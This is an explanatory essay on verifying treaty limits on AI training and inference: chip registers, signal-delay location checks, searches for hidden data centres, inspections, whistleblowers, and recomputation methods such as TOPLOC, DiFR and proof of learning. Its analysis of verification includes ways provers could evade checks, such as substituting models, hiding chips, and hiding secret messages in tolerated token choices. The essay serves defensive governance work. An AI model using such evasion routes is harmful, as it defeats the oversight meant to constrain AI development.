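*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that several of these checks would take about a year to implement. It guesses that developers would need at least another year to find training methods that evade them, if they could at all. That guess assumes that AI systems are not doing rapid research themselves, which may not be true when the agreement is needed most.

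Without such checks, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David [in Somerville], 2026). Checks on inference would let operators turn the data centres back on.

In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into this first stage. Lui still sees some use in it and does not want to rush into training verification. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Without it, the parties can verify only a complete halt, so a government that would accept a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP but not a halt would have no verifiable agreement to sign.

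A halt may also create new risks. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if an agreement delays training runs without slowing research on algorithms, unused improvements will pile up. They could produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities when training resumes, or a rival could steal them in the meantime. Larsen also relays Tom Davidson's objection that Plan A leaves a great deal of computing power as "dry tinder", which its owners could quickly redirect to AI research if the agreement collapsed.

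The two sides agree more than the title of Lui's post suggests, since Plan A includes verified training and Lui wants work on inference checks to continue. They differ mainly over how much to rely on the first stage. If training checks take five years to develop and work on them starts only after the inference checks are in place, the halt must last five more years or end before training can be verified. It therefore seems sensible to use inference-only checks first but develop both kinds now.

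### Aims that resist this treatment

Inspectors can't check a rule about a company's intentions, because two companies can run the same experiment and produce identical logs even if one wants to make its model safer and the other wants to make it more powerful. A rule can only require conduct that well-meaning companies would find easier to accept than other companies would, such as publishing the results.

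No number of good answers can confirm a promise that a model behaves safely in all conditions, though one bad answer can refute it. If a verifier tries 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At ten million requests a day, that would still allow up to about 10,000 failures daily. The 0.1% limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker will search for unusual ones.

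Adding a number to a rule does not necessarily make it checkable. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government might one day require companies to "incur less than 1% existential risk per month". The rule sets a threshold and a period, but two competent assessors could reach very different figures from the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues accept that risk assessment is subjective and that this makes the rule more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

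A limit on large runs does not cover research by a few people on little hardware. Sixty-four of the chips in the earlier example, running for 30 days, would perform about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the limit. That might be enough to test an idea that halves the compute needed for every later run. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with access to messages, work logs and code. The inspectors might notice such research there, but not in an office they didn't know about. Harack and colleagues also list mobile AI-enabled weapons among the activities that are hard to verify, for political as well as technical reasons.

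### A test for a well-formed claim

Before choosing any checks, a designer can put five questions to a draft:

1. Would both parties pick out the same object?
2. What number, or what mismatch, counts as a breach?
3. When does the period start and end, and when will the parties review the threshold?
4. What evidence would refute the claim, and can the verifier obtain it?
5. Could the prover satisfy the wording and still defeat the aim, for instance by splitting or relabelling the work?

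A draft rule might read, "The company will not use significant computing power to train dangerous models." This draft has no dates, the parties have no agreed way to identify a dangerous model, and "significant" could mean a thousand chip-hours or a hundred million. If a log showed an enormous training run, the company could reply that the model was not dangerous, and the log would not prove a violation. The company could evade the rule by choosing how to interpret it, without having to split up or relabel its work.

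A better version would read: "Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, the company did no training that brought the total compute used for any model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes earlier work on the same weights, work at every site and the generation of training data. The company will log every job on all its chips, and the verifier may choose a sample of jobs to rerun. The parties will review the limit in July 2027." The logs could refute this version, as long as they cover all the company's chips.

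## Count the chips and look for hidden data centres

Verification usually starts with hardware because job logs cover only the chips the verifier knows about, and work on an uncounted chip escapes every later check.

### Why chips are countable

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's proposal, gives TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China as examples. Inspectors at a handful of factories could count nearly every new chip before it reached a customer.

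Large data centres are also conspicuous. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Scher and Thiergart would still rely more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings, partly because a violator could spread a run over many small sites.

The parties have to decide how many chips anyone may keep without monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's ceiling for any training run. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance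 State* reports that some critics of Plan A called its chip rules a "global panopticon". A threshold like the draft treaty's would exempt ordinary computers, though it would cover some university laboratories.

### Building the register

The verifier can build a register of chips in five steps, each of which misses something.

| Step | What the verifier does | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct past production and sales | Compares factory output, invoices, customs records and buyers' accounts | Chips resold before tracking began; lost or false records |
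| Register chips | Links each serial number to an owner and a site | Chips whose owners never come forward |
| Follow transfers | Requires notice of every sale, move and scrapping | Smuggling; working chips reported as scrap |
| Inspect declared sites | Counts chips, checks serial numbers and installs cameras | Chips kept elsewhere; dummies that inspectors don't examine |
| Search for undeclared sites | Uses satellites, power records, intelligence and informants | Small, scattered or disguised sites |

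Suppose a country has made or imported 1,000,000 chips, exported 40,000 and scrapped 30,000. It should have 930,000 left. If inspectors find 905,000, the country has to explain the missing 25,000. Chips smuggled into the country do not create such a gap, because they are missing from both the import records and the declared sites. They do leave a gap in the country they came from, so the register has to cover exporting countries too.

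Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a site declares 10,000 chips and 1% of them are missing or fake, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those. Scher and Thiergart say such inspections could begin immediately, with security cameras to show whether chips leave afterwards.

Past sales are harder to reconstruct. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted one company's chips from its category for other owners. The mistake had inflated its estimate of the world total by around a million *H100-equivalents*, or about 5%. This unit expresses the computing power of different chips as a number of H100s. A government with access to invoices should do better, but the mistake shows that one bookkeeping error can easily exceed the number of chips a verifier is looking for.

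Smuggling adds much more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through third countries.

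American rules already call for exporters to check their customers. A Fudan University page describes checks on where the money comes from, who ultimately owns the buyer, and whether it was in business before October 2022, which helps expose shell companies. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the rules, has very limited resources. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a crackdown on smuggling as almost impossible for the bureau.

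A state can also make its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks fast memory. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. A register meant to miss no more than 1% or 2% of chips would still have to include Huawei's. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, because American sales records don't cover these chips.

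### Locating a chip by signal delay

A verifier can also check a chip's location. Satellite navigation would be weak evidence, because the operator could feed the receiver a false signal. Many proposals instead rely on timing a message between the chip and a known location. No message travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

A trusted server, often called a *landmark*, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The signature shows which chip replied, and the landmark measures how long the reply took. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. The signal travels both ways, so even at the vacuum speed, a chip that replies in *t* milliseconds is at most 150*t* km away.

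Suppose a cloud company says its chips are in Singapore, and a landmark there receives a reply from one of them after 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 km, or about 500 km if the signal travelled through fibre. China's island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip therefore can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, but it could be in Malaysia.

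An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so the chip can appear further from the landmark than it is, but not nearer. Busy networks also add delay, which can make a chip fail the test even when it is where its operator says it is. The landmark can reduce these false alarms by sending repeated requests and using the fastest reply.

Anyone who extracted the secret key from a chip in Shenzhen could have a cheap computer in Singapore respond in its place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem and expect that chips will need better protection against tampering. Older chips without the feature would need a second processor beside them. A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond, so the parties must agree how long this may last before inspectors visit. Even a perfect result does not show who uses the chip, since a customer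 in Beijing can rent one in Singapore over the internet.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for a law on the subject, says the method protects privacy. One landmark reveals only the rough area a chip is in, which may satisfy a cloud company. Several landmarks would narrow that area down, and an army might object to revealing even the rough area.

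### US law and Nvidia's software

Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025. The bill would give the commerce secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on the chips it covers, according to the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. It does not prescribe signal timing as the method. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* explains that chipmakers could use software, hardware or on-site inspections, and would have to tell the Department of Commerce if a chip turned up somewhere unexpected.

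In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays this from an interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so the evidence is one supporter's account of a conversation.

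In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the bill would probably join the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The House's version included it by December 8, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). That article cited a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. The requirement was not law at that point.

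In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a software service that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On November 30, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia itself would now require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software to prove where their chips are. A new head of compliance would report to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and to the board. *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) described the rule as covering "certain" overseas cloud providers.

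The timing suggests political pressure, since Huang was about to face questions in Congress about chips reaching China. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) mentions documents showing $13.3 billion in contracts involving one company, Megaspeed. A condition of sale can deter a cloud company that needs more chips from Nvidia, but it is much weaker against a state that already has the chips and can alter the software or disconnect the machines. Other governments would also have to trust Nvidia, which earns money from the sales it is policing.

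### China's questions about tracking

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under US export rules, and to provide supporting documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

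Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches or spyware either and should not have them. He argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit such features, and distinguished them from software tools that customers choose to use.

The regulator published no technical evidence for its suspicion, but Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter either. A chip has billions of transistors, and a buyer cannot easily show that none of them serves a hidden purpose. Baker and colleagues list a related task, scanning a finished chip to check that its layout matches the published design, as an open research problem. Until engineers can do that reliably, a Chinese buyer has to trust the maker.

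Timing a signed reply does not require a remote shutdown feature. A treaty could keep the two separate by letting both sides inspect the code, limiting the chip's reply to a signature and putting landmarks under joint control. But a location feature that the United States imposes to keep chips out of China will do little to reassure China, even if Chinese engineers could accept the same feature in an agreement that also let them locate American chips.

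### Satellites, power records and intelligence

A verifier can search for large hidden sites from outside. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* (2026) describes how staff at Epoch AI map American data centres from satellite images, building permits and other local records. Cooling equipment and new substations are hard to disguise, and infrared images may show waste heat, since chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

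This works less well in a country that keeps its permits secret. Epoch AI estimated that its public data on computing clusters covered only 10–20% of the world's computing power in early 2025, and about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Intelligence services see more than the public does, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that estimates of China's computing power vary widely and expresses hope that the US government has a better one.

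Electricity records can narrow the search. A site with 3,000 H100s draws about 4 megawatts, which would stand out in an empty warehouse but not in a large factory, since some aluminium smelters draw hundreds of megawatts. A state can also falsify the grid's records or generate power on site, so the verifier should compare the records with heat, fuel deliveries and what the factory produces.

Intelligence services can also recruit sources and intercept messages, but as Baker and colleagues point out, third parties cannot easily check their findings. Western services had been watching Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow before Iran told nuclear inspectors about it in September 2009. But in 2003 the United States and Britain went to war over Iraqi weapons programmes that later investigations found no longer existed. An accusation based only on secret sources may therefore persuade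 few other countries, even when it is right.

### What weapons inspectors could see

*Routine inspections* cover declared sites on an agreed schedule. Iraq passed them in the 1980s while running a secret uranium enrichment programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site that nuclear inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors had access to the declared nuclear material there but not to every building.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, but Iraq still obstructed them. That June, soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment. In September, Iraqi forces held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they refused to hand over documents they had found. The inspectors persisted, with the support of a Security Council that could impose sanctions, and exposed most of the nuclear programme.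 An AI inspectorate without such backing might have to surrender the evidence it finds.

The *Additional Protocol* of 1997, which states can choose to adopt, lets nuclear inspectors visit more kinds of places than before, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can also wipe surfaces and look for particles of uranium or plutonium, which may remain long after the equipment has gone, whereas chips leave no comparable trace.

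*Challenge inspections* let one country demand a search of a suspicious site in another. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse, but it can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the site's perimeter. The state can then cover equipment, log off computers and limit access to rooms unrelated to the suspicion. No member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, perhaps because a request is a serious accusation and a clean result would embarrass the accuser.

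A delay of 108 hours would give an operator time to remove hidden chips. Three thousand H100s fit in 375 servers weighing about 50 tonnes, which a few lorries could take away in a day. The power supply and cooling would still be there, but the operator could say they served an ordinary business. The convention partly deals with this by having the inspected state record vehicles that leave while the team waits. An AI agreement could let the inspectors watch the exits themselves within hours, with access to the rooms decided later.

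Real or claimed danger may also delay inspectors. After the suspected chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, an international team reached Damascus on April 14 but did not visit the site until April 21. Syrian and Russian officials cited security concerns, and a United Nations security team came under fire there. The concerns were plausible, but the delay gave anyone who wanted to tamper with the site another week.

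### Interviews and whistleblowers

Many people have to know about a large hidden project, including engineers, electricians and buyers of parts. Suppose 500 people know enough to report it and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is over 99%. With 50 people, it falls to about 39%. In practice, a state would choose loyal staff and tell most of them very little. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay.

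In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a whistleblower programme for reporting chip smuggling (NTD, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program*, 2026). Such a law can help a warehouse worker in Texas, but it can do little for an engineer whose own government runs a secret data centre. When the Israeli nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu revealed his country's weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, Israeli agents abducted him in Italy, and he spent 18 years in prison.

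An agreement can reduce this risk but not remove it. Each state could make it legal to tell the verifier about violations, but not to hand over weights or unrelated military secrets. The verifier could interview randomly chosen staff, each alone and for the same length of time, so that their employer cannot tell who revealed something. It could also wait before acting on a tip, then visit the site along with several other sites chosen at random. Other countries could offer residence and money to those in greatest danger, and to their whole families, before they report anything.

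Such rights can fail in practice, as they did in Iraq. In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without official observers, and outside the country with their families. By March 7, 2003, the chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Many wanted an official or a tape recorder in the room, probably to prove to the government that they had said nothing wrong. Their reluctance looked like evidence of hidden weapons, which Iraq turned out not to have, so a witness who refuses to talk may only be afraid.

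### How many chips could stay hidden

Plan A assumes that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and the chip makers' customer records would reveal the rest of the 98.5%. Epoch AI's correction implies that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, so the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000. If only China hid chips, 1.5% of its stock would be about 30,000, since Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that it had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

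The table shows how long these chips would take to complete a forbidden run, assuming, as before, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. It includes the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 (1.5% of the world's) | 10 days | 2.3 hours |
| 30,000 (1.5% of China's) | 96 days | 23 hours |
| 3,000 (one small site) | 2.6 years | 10 days |

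Either remainder would therefore be enough if one party controlled the chips and could connect them with sufficiently fast links. That speed may be hard to achieve. All 300,000 chips would draw around 400 megawatts if kept in one place, and spreading them over 100 sites would slow the training. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that decentralised training has so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of the largest runs. But a state with 30,000 chips could put them in ten ordinary-looking buildings linked by private fibre, which would be much easier than training over the public internet.

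To make a 10²⁶ FLOP run take at least a year, the verifier would have to keep any one party's hidden stock below about 7,900 chips, or 0.04% of the world total. No public estimate comes close to this precision, and the 90% range for smuggling into China alone spans 1.3 million chips. It is hard to see how the verifier could reach 98.5% coverage without finding most of the smuggled chips, which would take China's cooperation or very good intelligence.

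Plan A does not depend on preventing every large run. *Introducing Plan A* calculates that a country with 1.5% of its chips hidden would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. A secret model might break the FLOP limit in its first month and still be far weaker than what the declared data centres could build if the agreement collapsed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates such a collapse as a bigger risk than a covert project.

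The decade is a forecast, and it depends on how much the hidden project can learn from others. At the rate of algorithmic progress in the earlier example, 30,000 chips could do after three years what 240,000 could do at the start. Research leaked from declared laboratories would also help the project. But it would struggle to replace failed chips if inspectors controlled new production, and each extra year would give its staff another chance to talk. A treaty that relies on this forecast should require new estimates of both the hidden stock and algorithmic progress, perhaps every year, and lower the number of chips allowed outside monitored sites if either estimate rises.

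## Check declared computing work by repeating samples of it

A register of chips shows where the hardware is but not what it has computed. The verifier can check the prover's job records by *recomputation*, repeating part of the reported work to see whether the result matches. Because it repeats only part of the work, the verifier needs far fewer chips than the prover.

### From the record to the repeat

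Suppose a hospital pays for a large model to summarise patient files and wants to know whether its supplier has switched to a cheaper one. Suppliers of the same model do differ. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, mention tests of companies that served the open model Kimi K2. Some reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on a coarse measure of how the model used software tools, though bugs could explain that as easily as cheating. A verifier could check the hospital's supplier in six steps:

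1. The supplier stores a record of every answer, with the prompt, the output, the model version, the software settings and the *random seed*, a number that determines the model's random choices of words.
2. It sends the verifier a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights and to all of the day's records.
3. The verifier picks some of the records at random.
4. The supplier hands over those records, and the verifier checks that they match the commitment.
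5. Hardware that the verifier trusts runs the committed model on the same prompts with the same settings.
6. The verifier compares the new results with the recorded ones.

To make the commitment, the supplier runs each record through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, typically of 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the record produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same code. The supplier can then hash the codes in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one code remains, forming a structure called a *Merkle tree*. The final code can commit the supplier to a million records, and the supplier needs only about 20 of the intermediate codes to prove that a particular record was among them. The supplier should also add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise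 the verifier could guess a short prompt, hash it and see whether the code matches.

The supplier must commit to its answers before the samples are chosen. Otherwise, a supplier that had used the cheap model all day could wait until the verifier asked for answer number 48,211, run the expensive model on that one prompt and pass. Once the supplier has committed, a substituted answer no longer matches the code. The supplier must also be unable to predict the samples, or it could use the expensive model only for those. The two parties can draw the random numbers jointly, which also stops the verifier from selecting the records it would most like to read.

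*If you can't trust then verify* proposes dividing the verifier's work between two computers. One hashes every output but can do nothing else. The other repeats and analyses a small sample of the declared computation in a secure environment, perhaps a neutral data centre that protects both sides' secrets, and releases only a signed verdict.

A successful repeat shows that the declared model produces the recorded answer, but not that the customer received that answer. The hospital can check this by comparing the record with its own copies. A repeat also doesn't reveal work that the prover left out of the records. The verifier needs sensors or limits on the hardware to guard against such work.

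### How many samples the verifier needs

If a share *f* of the records is false, a single random sample misses the false ones with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* samples include at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of false records | Chance that 300 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
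| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | about 3 million |

If a fraction *f* of the records are false, the verifier needs roughly 3/*f* samples for a 95% chance of catching at least one, however many records there are. This works well against a prover that has to cheat often to gain anything. For example, a supplier can't halve its costs by switching models for one answer in a million. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (2025) also describes repeating work as particularly effective against lazy provers, because faking a result that will pass takes at least as much effort as computing the right one.

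Random samples are much less useful when a single violation does serious harm. A log might list a million jobs, one of which is a forbidden training run that used 20% of all the chip-hours. If the verifier picked 300 jobs at random, it would almost certainly miss that run. If it instead picked 14 chip-hours at random and examined the job running in each, it would have a 96% chance of finding the run. The parties could also cap the amount of computing one record may cover. Neither method helps much against a violation that is both small and rare, such as a single output that carries a secret message.

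A prover that keeps cheating risks being caught at every check, so one that fears discovery has to consider its total risk over time. If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 300 samples a week gives a 26% chance of finding a false record in any given week, but a 95% chance over ten weeks.

The formula holds only if the verifier recognises every false record it repeats. If it recognises only half of them, its chance of catching a prover with 1% false records falls from 95% to 78%. How many it recognises depends largely on how closely two honest runs of the same computation agree.

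### Why honest repeats differ

Chips store decimal numbers with limited precision and round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format cannot represent, so the chip rounds it to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0. In another example, a short calculation that should give 0.002 gives about that on Nvidia's A100 chip but 0 on its L40S.

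Different chips and software versions add numbers in different orders. Even on one chip, the order can depend on the *batch size*, the number of requests the server processes together. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and every later word depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the model Qwen-3-235B produced 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, although it was set to always pick the most likely word.

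The verifier can keep the answers from diverging by giving its copy of the model the whole recorded answer and checking each token (piece of text) given the recorded tokens before it. This also saves time, because a model can process many tokens of existing text at once but has to write new text one token at a time. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup in practice at three to five times.

### Setting a tolerance

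Small differences are unavoidable in many setups, so the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept. Karvonen and colleagues do this by running the declared model on trusted hardware in each configuration that counts as honest, such as different chips or different ways of dividing the model among chips. They score how far the honest results differ from a reference, average the scores over batches of tokens, and look for a threshold that few honest batches exceed. *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each model and each type of operation.

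The parties have to agree on which configurations to count as honest. For one model in the *DiFR* tests, results from a widely used program, HuggingFace Transformers, differed from the reference about as much as results from a server that had compressed the model's working memory to save money. Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace results out of their main honest group. Including them would have allowed a supplier to compress the memory and stay within the tolerance.

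The sampling formula applies to false alarms too. If each honest batch has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a verifier that checks 300 of them has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. After one failed batch, the verifier should therefore check more samples from the same server, or repeat the batch more strictly, before anyone makes an accusation.

### TOPLOC and DiFR

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares some of the model's *activations*, the thousands of intermediate values it computes for each token. While generating an answer, the supplier takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer after every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least, and encodes them as a polynomial. This needs 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space for the full set. The verifier later runs the text through its own copy of the model and checks whether its activations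 are close enough to the supplier's.

The tests covered three models with 8 to 10 billion weights: Llama 3.1 8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B. The method accepted every honest answer, even when the supplier and the verifier used different chips, and rejected every answer that came from a different model or a secretly altered prompt. It also caught 16-bit calculations that a supplier might pass off as 32-bit ones. The main comparison used 2,000 prompts, so finding no errors is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.15%.

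Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations, which matters because suppliers often save money by using fewer bits. Karvonen and colleagues judge that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect such changes. They also point out that the check cannot establish which model wrote the text. A supplier could have a small model write the answer, run the large model over it once in the cheaper bulk mode, and submit valid activations. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem and warn that customers could search for unusual prompts that make an honest supplier fail the check.

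Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, checks which tokens the supplier's system chose. Many systems choose each token by giving every candidate a score, adding a random number to each score and taking the highest total. If both parties use the same seed, they add the same random numbers, so an honest repeat nearly always picks the same token. In the paper's tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. When the tokens differ, the verifier measures how far the supplier's token falls below the highest total in the verifier's own calculation. If the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "lung" and 7.29 for "chest" and the supplier wrote "chest", the gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious. The customer or the verifier should set the seed, because a supplier that chose it could try many seeds until one produced the answer it wanted.

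The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million tokens from each model in each of nine configurations. Karvonen and colleagues measured accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and counted only thresholds with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 at detecting weights rounded to 4 bits, using at most 300 tokens. Detecting compressed working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because most of the tokens matched an honest server's.

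The results were weaker when the verifier had to allow for several kinds of chip. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard score could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness, or a simulated bug that, 1% of the time, replaced the model's chosen token with a random pick from its top two. Detection recovered when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the supplier, or gave more weight to rare large gaps.

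A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does, but sends 25–75% less data. It detected 4-bit rounding from two tokens. It cannot check the choice of words, so a verifier that can handle the extra records may want to use both versions. The models tested were all far smaller than the leading ones, and results may vary more between honest runs of larger models spread over many chips.

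### Exact repeats and their price

Any tolerance leaves the prover some freedom, which it could use to send secret messages. If it can choose between two acceptable candidates for 2% of its tokens, it could hide about 20 bits in every 1,000 tokens, or 25 megabytes a day in a service that produces 10 billion tokens daily. Sending a trillion one-byte weights this way would take more than a century, but a password or the description of a new algorithm would fit easily. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* recommends using repeats to push the capacity of such hidden channels below 0.01% before relying on them alone to slow training, and reports no known prototype that does this.

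Exact repeats would remove that freedom, and they are easier to achieve than the 80 different answers suggest. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran common inference software without changing it and got identical results down to the last bit. The type of chip, the software versions, the number format, the division of work among chips and the batch size all had to stay the same. Two A100s from different cloud companies produced the same output. The only unpredictable results came from some models with compressed weights, where the software added partial results in whatever order they arrived.

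The verifier may not need the same chips as the developer. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor and used it to predict every bit of a full pass through the small model Qwen 3 4B. Badash and colleagues reproduced large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in both training and inference, with a 100% success rate across three generations of Nvidia chips. An ordinary processor is much slower than an AI chip, so these imitations probably suit disputed samples better than routine checks.

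Operators can make inference repeatable by installing software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Cankaya reports that one such system, from Thinking Machines Lab, reduced tokens processed per second by about 20%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek described the overhead of its own as minimal. Cankaya's alternative is to keep the existing software and record the batch size, a single whole number, each time the model runs. This adds almost no overhead for the prover, but the verifier then has to recreate the prover's setup.

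A reader of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* objected that a single unpredictable component, or any software update, could stop a repeated computation from exactly matching the original. After the author pointed to Cankaya's experiments, the reader dropped the objection for inference but not for training.

### Repeating part of a training run

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed *proof of learning*, originally so that developers could prove that a model was theirs. The developer saves *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at intervals during training, and records which data it used between them. A verifier repeats the training from selected checkpoints and accepts the record if each result is close enough to the next checkpoint. Within two years, other researchers had constructed false records that passed this test and took less computation than real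 training, partly by exploiting the difference the test allowed.

Shavit's 2023 plan for monitoring large training runs included checks of this kind, and used snapshots from the chips to show that the declared training history came from them. That year, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud developed *proof of training data*, which also ties the run to the data and starting seed that the developer committed to. A model temporarily does better on text it has just seen, so their method looks for this effect in a checkpoint. If the effect is missing for the data that the developer claims to have just used, the claim is doubtful. Their tests caught the attacks on proof of learning that researchers had published by then.

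Under a scheme that combines these ideas, the developer commits before the run to the code, the training data and its order, and the seed for the initial weights. During the run it commits to each checkpoint, so only short codes leave the building. Afterwards the verifier picks intervals at random, repeats each from its opening checkpoint and compares the result with the closing checkpoint. It also checks that the first checkpoint follows from the seed and that the last one is the model now in use. Each interval ends at the checkpoint where the next begins, so together they connect the random initial weights to the finished model.

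The chain can also support a claim about the size of the run. Training a standard model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token, so a model with a trillion weights and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below a limit of 10²⁶. Somebody still has to examine the data to see what the model could learn from it.

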